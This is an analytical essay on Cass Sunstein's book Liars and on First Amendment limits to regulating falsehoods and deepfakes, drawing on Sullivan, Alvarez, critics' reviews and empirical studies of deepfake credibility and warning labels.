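# Cass Sunstein's Liars (2021) on deepfakes, doctored video and the regulation of falsehood

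## The book and the American law of false statements

*Liars: Falsehoods and Free Speech in an Age of Deception* is a short book by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, published by Oxford University Press in March 2021. Sunstein asks when a government committed to free speech may act against false statements, and answers, roughly, that it seldom may, but more often than American courts now allow. These statements include deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings, made with AI, that show people doing or saying things they never did or said. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits such regulation because it forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so Facebook may set its own rules. A falsehood is any untrue statement of fact, and a lie is a falsehood that the speaker knows to be untrue.

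Sunstein teaches at Harvard Law School. He clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall, and from 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Outside the law he is best known for *Nudge*, a book he wrote with the economist Richard Thaler about steering people's choices without compelling them. He brings the same interest in psychology to false speech. Heller (2021), in *Professor Cass Sunstein on Falsity and Free Speech*, records him telling an audience of media lawyers that false beliefs are harder to dislodge than free speech lawyers like to think.

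Much of the book's argument first appeared in a law review article, *Falsehoods and the First Amendment* (Sunstein 2020), which covers the reasons for protecting false statements, then libel, then deepfakes. Some of the article's sentences reappear in the book almost word for word. The book, which has nine chapters, also covers the ethics of lying, and it suggests five reforms of libel law where the article suggested three, as the media-law scholar Clay Calvert (2021) reports in his review of *Liars*.

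Sunstein told Andy Fitch in an interview in *Optimal Chill* that he had originally planned "a kind of manifesto in favor of regulating damaging falsehoods". A commercial publisher was keen to have it, but he came to doubt that he could make the case and went to an academic press instead. As he wrote, he found the old arguments for leaving falsehoods alone stronger than he had expected, so much of the finished book defends people's freedom to be wrong.

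### New York Times v. Sullivan

Under the old common law, a person whose reputation suffered from a false statement could sue for libel without showing that the speaker had been careless or dishonest. The U.S. Supreme Court changed that for public officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Four years earlier, the *Times* had run a full-page advertisement appealing for money for the civil rights movement and for Martin Luther King's legal defence. The advertisement said that student protesters in Montgomery, Alabama had sung "My Country, 'Tis of Thee", when they had sung the national anthem. It also said that their dining hall had been padlocked, which was false, and that the police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued, although the advertisement did not name him. About 394 of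 that day's roughly 650,000 copies had circulated in Alabama, and Sullivan did not try to prove that he had lost any money. A jury awarded him the full $500,000 he asked for, a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law.

The Supreme Court reversed, concerned that such verdicts would deter people from saying true things. A critic may believe a statement, and be right, and still doubt whether he can prove it in court or afford to try, so allowing truth as a defence does not solve the problem. The Justices reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in free debate and that the law has to leave them some "breathing space". They held that a public official cannot win damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term is misleading, because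 it has nothing to do with spite. Later decisions extended the rule to celebrities and other public figures, and *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) required even private people to prove negligence.

### United States v. Alvarez

After *Sullivan*, deliberate liars could still be sued for libel, and for decades the Court repeatedly said that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. In 2012 it had to decide whether this meant that the First Amendment does not protect them.

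Xavier Alvarez, newly elected to a water district board in California, told a board meeting that he was a wounded ex-marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served. The Stolen Valor Act made it a federal crime to claim a military decoration falsely, punishable by up to a year in prison if the claim concerned the highest honours. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the statute, and he won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. No single line of reasoning had a majority, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains.

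Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four Justices, applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Laws that single out speech for its content normally face this test unless the speech belongs to one of a few old categories, such as fraud, defamation or incitement, and Kennedy found no such category for falsehood in general. He agreed that the integrity of the medal was a compelling interest. But the government had no evidence that false claims lower the public's opinion of medals, and the U.S. Courts' *Holding* quotes him suggesting that the outrage at Alvarez might even raise it. A gentler remedy was also available in counterspeech, which means answering a false statement with a true one instead of punishing or removing it. MTSU's *United States v. Alvarez* reports his suggestion that the government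 could publish a database of the real recipients. His larger fear was that if Congress could punish this lie, nothing would stop it from drawing up an endless list of others, and he invoked Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits and the alternatives. He concluded that the Act failed this test too, because it covered lies told at home or among friends, where they seldom hurt anyone, but he thought a narrower law might pass. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that lies about medals do real harm, serve no legitimate interest and deserve no protection. Even he was wary of laws against falsehood in history, religion or the social sciences, where he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter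 of truth".

*Alvarez* looks less absolute than Kennedy's rhetoric, because only four Justices wanted strict scrutiny for a lie of this kind. The other five would have left the legislature more room to regulate such lies.

### Five reasons to protect falsehoods

Sunstein approaches the general question through an imaginary False Information Act, in which Congress makes it a civil wrong to publish anything false, punishable by a one-dollar penalty and an order to stop. He thinks the Act is plainly unconstitutional, but that the Supreme Court has never properly explained why. He collects five reasons, several of them from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). He thinks each has some force, but that even together they do not settle the matter.

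Governments make mistakes about what is true, and those mistakes tend to be convenient for them. Mill even wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". Sunstein answers that an independent tribunal, preferably a court, should decide what is false, with a high burden of proof. If the risk of error is especially worrying, it should punish only where no reasonable doubt remains. Courts already make such judgments in cases of perjury, fraud, false advertising and pretending to be a federal agent. He then considers a better version of Mill's argument, which holds that officials err so often that a flat rule protecting false statements, absent a powerful showing of harm, is better than judging case by case. He is not persuaded, because it still seems fair to punish some lies that do only modest harm, such as a job applicant's false claim to a state employer that she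 competed in the Olympics.

The political scientist Joseph Uscinski (2021), in *Why We (Still) Shouldn't Censor Misinformation*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, doubts that such a tribunal could be very independent. He adds that political leaders, who spread many of the falsehoods, are unlikely to punish themselves. *Sullivan* is awkward for Sunstein because a jury reached the $500,000 verdict and the state's highest court affirmed it, with no executive official deciding anything. Sunstein is aware of this. He describes the suit as an attack on the civil rights movement and warns of partisan juries. But the trial judge in Alabama had told the jury to presume falsity, so a high burden of proof on Sullivan would probably have helped more than formal independence.

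Courts most often justify protecting false statements by citing the chilling effect: fear of punishment for false speech silences true or valuable speech as well. People are seldom certain, so someone who is eighty percent sure that a candidate has done something terrible may keep quiet if a mistake is punishable. The loss falls mostly on those who would have liked to know. Sunstein replies that the ban on perjury must deter a few truthful witnesses too, and nobody wants to repeal it. A law should be judged by how much truth and how much falsehood it chills, and what each is worth. Society needs some chill, he writes, and should look for "an optimal level of it". This is sensible, but it requires quantities that Sunstein does not supply. Perjury is also a rather easy example, because a court can order a witness to testify, whereas a person wondering whether to post an accusation online can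 decide not to.

Mill held that people can learn from falsehoods, because a truth nobody challenges becomes a "dead dogma" and people understand their own opinions better when they have to defend them. Sunstein accepts this argument for false claims like "the moon landing was faked". He finds it far too high-minded when a man impersonates a police officer, because the public gains nothing from having to find him out. People also have limited attention, and many will believe a statement without checking it if it fits what they already think.

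Sunstein adds a point that Mill did not stress, which is that hearing falsehoods shows citizens what their neighbours believe. This is worth knowing when many of them think that vaccines cause autism. He says the point applies to sincere errors but hardly at all to lies, since liars are not reporting what they believe. Even with sincere errors, the harm from letting a falsehood spread may outweigh the benefit of learning who believes it.

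The final worry is practical: bans may drive beliefs underground, where nobody argues with them and being forbidden makes them more appealing. Sunstein replies that this depends on the falsehood and the country. He is unsure that Holocaust denial should be allowed to circulate openly everywhere, and he cannot see what anyone would lose if false claims to the Medal of Honor went underground. Uscinski takes the worry more seriously. He argues that trials would publicize the falsehoods and make martyrs of the people who spread them, and that believers would take persecution as a sign that they have important secret knowledge.

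Without good evidence on the costs and benefits, Sunstein settles for a presumption that the First Amendment protects false statements unless the government can show that they threaten serious harm it cannot avoid in a way that better protects speech. He refines this presumption with four factors: the speaker's state of mind and the size, likelihood and timing of the harm.

### The quarrel with the two cases

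Calvert quotes the book as calling the *Alvarez* ruling "wrong, even preposterous". The article had been milder, giving the current law "something like two and a half cheers". Sunstein's objection can be inferred from his answers to the five reasons, hardly any of which applies to a man who knowingly invents a medal. He also calls the plurality "myopic" for tying its exceptions to old categories when new kinds of falsehood can do comparable damage. He thinks its faith in counterspeech is outdated, and in the talk that Heller recorded he sided with Alito and called the opinion "so 2012". In a newspaper column a month later, Sunstein (2021) compared lies to cockroaches, which can never be completely eliminated.

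Calvert thinks Sunstein "somewhat oversells" United States v. Alvarez. On Calvert's reading, the case concerned a very badly drafted law, the Stolen Valor Act, which applied to a false claim made anywhere, at any time, to anyone, even in a whisper at home. The ABA Journal pointed out that the Act had no intent requirement, so a person who honestly confused a Purple Heart with a Medal of Honor would break it. Kennedy indicated that lies told for material gain were a different matter, and Congress acted on that distinction. In 2013 President Obama signed a new Stolen Valor Act, which covers only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

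Calvert seems to have the better argument about what the case decided. Congress could respond the next year by adding one element to the offence, which suggests that *Alvarez* did not create much of a right to lie. Sunstein's example in the talk was a candidate who seeks votes by citing an invented medal, but Alvarez already had his seat and, according to SCOTUSblog, lied for no apparent reason. Part of Sunstein's complaint is still valid, because plenty of harmful lies neither earn the liar money nor count as libel, such as a false report that a candidate wants to repeal the Second Amendment. After *Alvarez*, federal appeals courts struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota and Ohio.

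Sunstein is harsher about *Sullivan* in print than in person. He wrote in 2020 that it "badly overshot the mark" and was "a bit of a dinosaur". He argued that it would be a miracle if a rule from 1964 suited the internet, where anybody can spread a libel in moments. Actual malice is so hard to prove that officials, actors and singers mostly have no remedy, and voters are harmed too when a falsehood leads them to misjudge a candidate. Speaking to the media lawyers, he said that he had not criticised the actual malice standard itself, only its use to rule out mild remedies such as an online correction or a token payment. Heller raised the worry that politicians would use easier libel suits to punish the press. Sunstein agreed that this was a real danger, but he was not sure whether to meet it with a rule like *Sullivan*'s or with limits on suits by sitting officials.

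He also noticed a tension between the two cases. If someone knowingly and falsely says that a presidential candidate committed a violent crime, *Sullivan* lets the candidate sue, but the logic of *Alvarez* implies that the candidate should have to rely on counterspeech. One can reconcile the cases through history, since libel is an old exception, or through harm, since a libel does more damage than a boast and is harder to answer. Sunstein's larger argument depends on the explanation from harm, because deepfakes are too new to fall under an exception justified only by its age.

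### Whether falsehood has grown

Calling a precedent a dinosaur implies that the world has changed. In *Liars*, Sunstein (2021) grants that lying is ancient but argues that the present is in many respects worse, because social media platforms carry damaging lies to billions of people. Uscinski replies that it isn't clear the public is any more prone to believe misinformation than it used to be. If it is, he suspects that prominent politicians are mostly to blame, and he points to a century of research finding that people usually adopt new information only when it fits their existing worldview. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Liars in High Places* makes the related criticism that Sunstein largely overlooks governments, the media and technology companies as agents and amplifiers of misinformation.

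The evidence Sunstein relies on in the article does not settle this. He cites a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, which found that false news spreads faster online than true news. But the study does not compare one era with another, and a story can spread widely without many people believing it. Most of his replies to the five reasons would still hold if Uscinski were right, because they rest on perjury, fraud and other offences that are centuries old. The charge that *Sullivan* is out of date depends more on things having changed, though perhaps only on the narrower point that a private person with no audience can now do the kind of damage to a stranger's reputation that once took a newspaper.

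## When a deepfake or other falsehood may be regulated

Under the general principle of *Liars*, as Calvert quotes it, a falsehood loses its protection only if it threatens "serious harm that cannot be avoided through a more speech-protective route". The government must therefore prove both that the harm is serious and that no measure less restrictive of speech would prevent it. Even a deliberate lie stays protected if a correction would prevent the harm.

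### Four factors and a score

The easiest case for regulation is the one Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made famous, a man who falsely shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. He knows there is no fire, and the crush starts before anyone can correct him. Sunstein's four factors (the speaker's state of mind and the size, likelihood and timing of the harm) roughly match the features of this example. Calvert traces them to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court's decision on incitement to violence, with the concern for the speaker's knowledge added from *Sullivan*.

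Sunstein's later paper, *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods?* (2022), divides each factor into four levels. He admits that harm runs along a continuum and that the levels are only a convenience. The case for protecting the speech gets stronger down each column.

| State of mind | Size of harm | Likelihood of harm | Timing of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Grave | Certain | Immediate |
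| Reckless | Moderate | Probable | In the near future |
| Negligent | Minor | Improbable | Reasonably soon |
| Reasonable but mistaken | None | Highly improbable | In the distant future |

In his interview with Fitch, Sunstein suggested scoring a statement from zero to four on each factor and adding the scores to judge how strong the case for regulation is. He did not score any examples there, so the scores below are illustrative and not his. Alvarez's claim to the Medal of Honor gets four for state of mind, because he was lying. It gets perhaps one for the size of the harm, one for its likelihood and none for timing, since any damage to the medal's prestige would be gradual, for a total of six out of sixteen. A fake video of a candidate praising Hitler, released two days before a vote, gets four for state of mind if its maker is lying, four for the size of the harm because it might change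 the result, three for likelihood and four for timing, for a total of fifteen.

A voter who reposts the video in the honest and reasonable belief that it is real scores zero for state of mind but still eleven in total, far more than Alvarez. That seems right if the remedy is to take the video down but wrong if it is to fine the voter, and the total is the same in both cases. Adding the factors also gives odd results for trivial lies. A man who falsely tells his brother that nobody liked his wedding speech does minor harm, but he scores thirteen because he knows he is lying and the harm is immediate and nearly certain. Multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood would make more sense. Sunstein offered the scoring in passing, and it is probably best treated as a checklist, with serious harm as a threshold to meet before any scores are added.

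Likelihood is the hardest factor to judge in advance. Fitch asked about a politician who says he obviously won the 2020 election in all fifty states. Sunstein answered that the government should give such claims broad latitude, because it would struggle to prove that the politician was lying deliberately and because grave harm was unlikely to occur before anyone could reply. He then conceded that the first weeks of 2021, when a crowd stormed the Capitol, had raised questions about all of this reasoning.

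### The test for deepfakes

Sunstein proposed a more specific test for deepfakes in the 2020 article. Under it, the government may regulate or ban a deepfake if the fact that it is a deepfake is neither reasonably obvious nor "explicitly and prominently disclosed", and if it threatens serious personal embarrassment or harm to someone's reputation. He intends the harm condition to cover more than libel. He applies the same test to doctored videos, which are real videos altered, by any technique, so that they misrepresent what people did or said.

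Sunstein lists seven imaginary deepfakes but does not discuss them one by one. Three of them show a high school student, Jane Jones, in a romantic situation with a teacher; a candidate, Philip Cross, endorsing Hitler and the Holocaust; and the Attorney General looking drunk and disoriented. These videos meet both conditions if they look real and carry no label. A Labrador dancing like Michael Jackson and a Mona Lisa talking like a teenager meet neither. The Beatles playing Taylor Swift songs counts as whimsy or satire, since two of the band are dead and viewers will know it never happened.

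In the remaining example, the video shows John Simons, who is eighty, taking an "energy pill" and then playing a fierce game of basketball. Many viewers might believe it, but it makes Simons look good, so the test doesn't cover it. Those with a grievance are the pill's buyers, who would have to rely on false advertising law.

The test does not mention the speaker's state of mind, which is strange because state of mind comes first in the list of four factors. Someone who innocently shares the Cross video meets both conditions as fully as the person who made it. Sunstein says the ordinary libel rules apply to a libellous deepfake, so Cross would have to prove actual malice to win libel damages. But the test would apparently require no proof of fault for a deepfake that is embarrassing but not libellous, so the lesser injury would be easier to remedy. Sunstein would presumably add a fault requirement,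 at least before anyone had to pay a penalty.

Sunstein doubts that labelling deepfakes is enough, though defenders of *Alvarez* might argue that the government should require only a label because that protects speech more. A database like the one the plurality suggested for medals would not undo the damage to a woman whom a video shows endorsing a position she despises. According to Gabriel Schoenfeld's review in Persuasion, *Liar Liar First Amendment on Fire?*, the book favours disclosure rules at a minimum and an outright ban on defamatory deepfakes.

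### Whether video differs from words

Even if the law protects someone who writes "I saw the Attorney General looking drunk and disoriented", Sunstein argues that it can treat a deepfake with the same content differently, because video seems to authenticate itself and is therefore more credible. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Viewers can't tell a good deepfake from reality with either system. After they learn the truth through System 2, they may still believe what they saw through System 1, which Sunstein compares to "a kind of mental echo".

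However, Sunstein says much the same about words. He told the media lawyers in Heller's recording that people have a "truth bias", so that some part of the mind believes what it hears even when the claim is implausible. He told Fitch that many people who hear a false statement, and are told at the same time that it is false, later remember it as true. If spoken and written lies also have this lasting effect, it cannot explain why video deserves special treatment. He would need evidence that the effect of video is stronger.

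Many specialists consider video deepfakes a greater threat than false text. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* reports a survey (2026) in which 54 experts rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.19 on a seven-point scale and the threat from text at 5.57, although they ranked text first for health misinformation. Experiments, however, mostly suggest that video is no more deceptive. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-style news feed, which for some included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as video, audio or text. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42 percent, the audio 44 percent and the text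 42 percent. The video did not lower opinions of Warren significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 papers in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found only six that compared deepfakes with text or photographs. Two of the six found deepfakes more vivid and credible, two found them no more credible than text, and two found them no better at planting false memories. The review does contain some support for the mental echo, because in one experiment a deepfake damaged people's attitudes towards a politician even though they did not find it credible.

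*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that video can even help people spot a fake. The researchers showed 501 participants 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. The participants judged 57 percent correctly from transcripts, 64 percent from silent video, 81 percent from audio and 86 percent from video with sound. People seem to rely more on how a politician speaks than on what he says. This advantage may not last, since in a later experiment people recognised 83 percent of the deepfakes that used a human impersonator's voice but only 72 percent of those that used a synthetic one.

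These results weaken Sunstein's argument about video more than his general position. If a written lie about a senator fools as many people as a fake video does, his general principle would let the government act against either, provided the harm were serious enough. But he cannot easily maintain the article's claim that deepfakes may be regulated even when the same content in words may not.

### Forged evidence

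In *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020), Marc Blitz, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, gives a different reason for treating video separately, one that does not depend on video being more persuasive or more harmful. He imagines that Alvarez had backed up his story with a fake video of President Reagan hanging the medal round his neck. People who only hear Alvarez's claim know that they are relying on his word, but people who watch the video think they are checking his word against something he does not control.

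Blitz thinks the First Amendment lets people put falsehoods into their own statements and stories, but does not let them secretly author everything their audience uses to check those statements. Federal law already forbids making military medals without authorisation. Blitz thinks the government could also forbid a fake official register of medal winners, and he reads all the Justices in *Alvarez* as agreeing. He calls such fakes "non-testimonial falsehoods", and argues that a deceptive deepfake is more like a counterfeit register than a boast. His position still allows art such as *Forrest Gump*, whose makers did not present their scene of Lyndon Johnson decorating Tom Hanks's character as a record of a real event.

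This is a better argument than Sunstein's for regulating video specifically, though it depends on people continuing to treat recordings as evidence. Blitz draws on the philosopher Regina Rini, who thinks that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" to what people tell one another, because they can settle disputes between witnesses. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, denies that only recordings play this role and regards deepfakes as one source of misinformation among others. Viewers can also doubt real footage. The second part of the Barari experiment used a genuine clip in which Barack Obama hinted to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Only 20 percent of Democrats accepted it as authentic, compared with 50 percent of Republicans.

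Blitz foresees that deepfakes may make audiences as wary of video as they are of talk. He argues that courts should still protect people's reliance on video, much as they have adapted the law of police searches to keep new surveillance technology from reducing privacy. His argument seems most convincing for a fake presented as footage from a security camera or police body camera, and less so for a clip of unknown origin on social media. In practice, he asks for less regulation than Sunstein does. He would apply intermediate scrutiny and forbid the government to favour any viewpoint, and he expects disclosure requirements to be the most likely to be upheld.

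### What counts as reasonably obvious

Sunstein concedes that "reasonably obvious" is fuzzy. He leaves courts to decide how a reasonable person would see a given deepfake, as they judge what is reasonable elsewhere in the law, and expects clearer standards to emerge from the cases. He wrote in 2020 that most cases are easy, because some fakes are extremely hard to tell from the real thing and others are plainly a product of technology.

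Fakes that viewers can spot by their flaws have become rarer since then. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 American adults to sort 18 short clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The clips were silent, which may explain part of the result, since Groh's participants did about as well with silent video of politicians. People who were more confident than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips.

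If viewers can no longer identify a fake from the picture itself, a court will have to rely on whether the event is plausible, and this interferes with the other half of Sunstein's test. In another task in the Barari experiment, people tried to pick out the fakes from a set of news videos. Only 21 percent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation. People were more likely to recognise the more sensational fakes. So the deepfakes that would embarrass someone most may also be the most obvious, and a court could conclude that no reasonable person would believe that a candidate had praised Hitler on camera. The three points for likelihood in the illustration above therefore look rather high. A subtler fake, in which the candidate hesitates a little too long before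 condemning Hitler, might do more harm because people would believe it.

It is also unclear how many people a fake must fool before it no longer counts as obvious. Even the resignation video fooled about one viewer in nine, which would be millions of people in a national electorate. A reasonable-person standard does not count most of them, and probably cannot, since some people will believe nearly any satire.

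### Flattering fakes and the Dirty Tricks Act

A deepfake that makes someone look heroic causes no embarrassment and damages no reputation, so it falls outside the two-condition test no matter how many people it deceives. But it may still mislead voters. Sunstein addresses this problem, for both words and deepfakes, with another imaginary statute, the Dirty Tricks Act. The Act would fine people for knowingly spreading lies about candidates for public office, and it might also cover negligent falsehoods. It would apply to a false claim that a candidate competed in the Olympics or served with distinction in the army, and to damaging falsehoods that are not libelous, such as a story that she spent six months in Moscow studying Karl Marx when she has never been there.

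Sunstein finds this one difficult. If the rule in *Sullivan* extends beyond libel, a law against knowing lies about candidates has a strong constitutional basis. *Alvarez* implies that the Act is unconstitutional, except where a lie causes serious harm that counterspeech cannot sufficiently reduce. In 2020 he ended mostly with questions, asking whether the Constitution really forbids any sanction for a deliberate lie that damages the democratic process. In *A Framework for Regulating Falsehoods* (2022), he takes the firmer position that the government should be able to protect that process by regulating some falsehoods that defame nobody.

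The danger of partisan enforcement is greater here than with libel. A libel suit needs a plaintiff who claims that the falsehood hurt him, but a candidate is unlikely to complain about a video that shows him rescuing a child. The complaint would come from his opponent or an official. Sunstein wants an independent agency, similar to the Federal Election Commission, to enforce the Dirty Tricks Act, with modest fines and a right to a retraction. He also thinks that a law against falsehoods about one party's candidates, or about the President alone, would be hard to defend. Those safeguards help, but the agency would still have to decide in the middle of a campaign whether a candidate's war record was false or only exaggerated. The decision is usually simpler with a deepfake, because the agency only has to determine whether the event in the video took place. An Act limited to deepfakes would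 therefore be easier to defend than the one he describes.

### Sexual deepfakes and manipulation

Sunstein writes that if people do not believe a deepfake is real, "there should be no harm". That is true of a deepfake of the Beatles, but a pornographic deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. Under his test, the government may not act against someone who puts a classmate's face into a sexual video and clearly labels it as fake, because the label meets the disclosure requirement. Sunstein notes that deepfake pornography is pervasive and that the law can still regulate obscene material, but he does not discuss pornographic deepfakes that are labelled as fake.

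The law professors Franks and Waldman had already argued in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* (2019) that sexual deepfakes injure a person's dignity in a way that no reply can correct, because the video turns the person into an object of sexual entertainment against her will. They compare this to publishing someone's real nude photograph, home address or sexual orientation. Those disclosures are true, so the wrong cannot be deceiving the audience, and a label that corrects the deception does not remove the injury. Franks and Waldman also stress that such fakes are nearly indistinguishable from real footage, so a label might reduce the damage to a woman's reputation, but it would not give her back control over the use of her body.

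Franks and Waldman also reverse the usual argument about the chilling effect. Anyone's photographs can be used to make a deepfake, so the threat of one drives people, especially women, to censor themselves or leave social media. They argue that a legislature that declines to regulate has still decided whose speech to chill. Sunstein should be receptive to this argument, since he wants the law to count chilling effects on both sides. His article also suggests a remedy that would fit it, a right to sue over deepfakes that might create "a kind of property right in one's person". Such a right could rest on the lack of consent and would not require anyone to be fooled, but he leaves it as a suggestion, and his test still depends on deception.

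Sunstein (2025) has since moved somewhat from falsehood towards manipulation. According to its summary, *Deepfakes*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, argues that deepfakes "may be deceptive; they are certainly manipulative". It calls them a clear and present danger to individual autonomy, reputation, commerce, politics and democracy, and urges strong steps against those that manipulate people in ways that cause economic or political harm. This test is wider than the article's in one respect, because a flattering fake of a candidate could cause political harm without embarrassing anybody. It is less clear that the test covers labelled pornography, because humiliating a private person is not obviously an economic or political harm, and a viewer who has read the label is hard to describe as manipulated.

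## Labels, removal and other remedies

A government that may act against a falsehood can do so without banning it. Sunstein described to Fitch four kinds of response. The most severe is a criminal charge, followed by a civil penalty, which carries no threat of jail. Third is required disclosure, which might be a retraction by the speaker or a label such as "FALSE" or "DISPUTED". The mildest leaves the statement up but slows its spread, by showing it to fewer people or making users look at a rebuttal before they share it.

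The milder tools come largely from the platforms. Sunstein told Heller's audience that he was slightly embarrassed to have noticed only late in writing the book that Facebook and Twitter had been developing "a kind of common law" for controlling misinformation. Judges had never had such fine-grained tools, only damages, fines and prison sentences. He thinks lawmakers now have more options, though he left open whether they should use them.

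The wider range of remedies also makes bans harder to justify, because Sunstein's general principle rules out a ban wherever a label would prevent the harm. The case for removing deepfakes therefore depends partly on how well labels work.

### Damages, corrections and takedown

Sunstein's most specific proposals concern libel, and he offers them as sketches that need more study. He would cap damages, in the extreme case at one dollar. A speaker who lost would still face a public finding that he had not told the truth, and Sunstein expects most speakers to care about that. He would also create a general right to a correction. If someone clearly showed that a statement was false and damaging, the newspaper, broadcaster or platform would have a reasonable time to publish a prominent correction, and would owe modest damages if it refused. He thinks public figures should have these remedies even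 for falsehoods that were merely negligent.

A cap on damages, even at a dollar, would not limit a newspaper's legal fees. Sunstein said in the talk that he worries about the expense of defending libel suits, and Heller pointed out that easier suits could increase it. Under the actual malice rule, a court can often dismiss a case without deciding whether the statement was true, because the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. To order a correction, however, a court would have to decide what is true. Heller's example was Johnny Depp's suit in England, where the newspaper had to prove its allegation and the trial took weeks of testimony. Corrections would work better if a quick and cheap tribunal could order them, but the article does not include a design for one.

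The third proposal is notice and takedown, which requires a platform to remove material once someone has properly notified it that the material is unlawful. American copyright law has had such a rule since 1998, and Sunstein would extend it to libel. Congress would first have to amend Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Sunstein thinks the world is probably better off for having had Section 230, and he does not want to repeal it. But he finds it very hard to defend a law that lets Facebook leave up a post after the victim has pointed out that a court held it libellous.

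A duty limited to such cases would help few people, because most victims of libel never sue. Sunstein would therefore also require platforms to remove material in very clear cases, where there is no reasonable doubt. Platforms would then have to decide which cases are clear, although he says that they are not courts and should not have to adjudicate. Because a platform would risk damages for wrongly leaving a post up but nothing for removing a true one, a cautious company would probably remove some true speech too.

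For deepfakes, Sunstein suggests either an independent commission or a civil claim modelled on libel, and finds the civil claim more interesting. Fines and lawsuits are of little use against someone nobody can identify, so takedown is probably the remedy that matters for anonymous deepfakes. Congress has since imposed a takedown duty for intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, in the Take It Down Act of 2025.

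### Whether a warning is enough

Sunstein likes disclosure because it leaves people free to watch a video and make up their own minds. But he told Fitch that the argument for taking some things down is stronger than it looks, because a falsehood can still influence people after it has been corrected. For the same reason, he wondered whether people should see the evidence against a statement before the statement itself.

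In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings given before people watched a deepfake. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute deepfake in which an invented local official, John Carter, admitted in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some had just read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning "impossible to say".

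In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who had read that this particular video was fake, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The gap between warned viewers and the control group was 0.60 standard deviations in this experiment and 0.96 in the first. Distrust of the warning doesn't fully explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was fake, but on average they thought Carter just as guilty as the whole warned group did.

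These figures may well overstate the problem. Carter does not exist, so participants knew almost nothing about him beyond what the experiment told them, whereas people who watch a deepfake of a real senator have other information to draw on. Some participants may also have treated the deepfake as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky concede they cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations pointed to it.

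Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, ran two larger experiments for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, each with 1,250 people in the UK. This time the deepfake showed a witness accusing an invented politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers again thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment, a voiceover told some participants that the witness had fraud convictions. Combined with the warning, this only halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor. But the comparison with the control group is a slightly unfair test of warnings, because that group saw no video and never heard the accusation, while the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false". A viewer who took those words literally might reasonably have stayed a little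 suspicious of the politician.

A fuller correction may do better. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20 percent. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers debriefed them, but voters seldom get a debriefing. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which standard fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations.

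Sunstein is therefore probably right that disclosure is not always enough, but this is a problem for his own two-condition test, which protects any deepfake that carries an explicit and prominent disclosure. If someone made a video like Carter's about a real official and put a clear warning in front of it, the test would protect the video even though it would probably still harm the official. Sunstein could exclude grave accusations from this protection, but the government would then be restricting speech that is openly presented as fake, as parody is.

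Platforms mostly use gentler labels, which describe how an image was made but not whether it misleads. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, about half the effect of one saying that the image was manipulated (0.27). The plain "AI-generated" label did not make people significantly less willing to share the post in either experiment.

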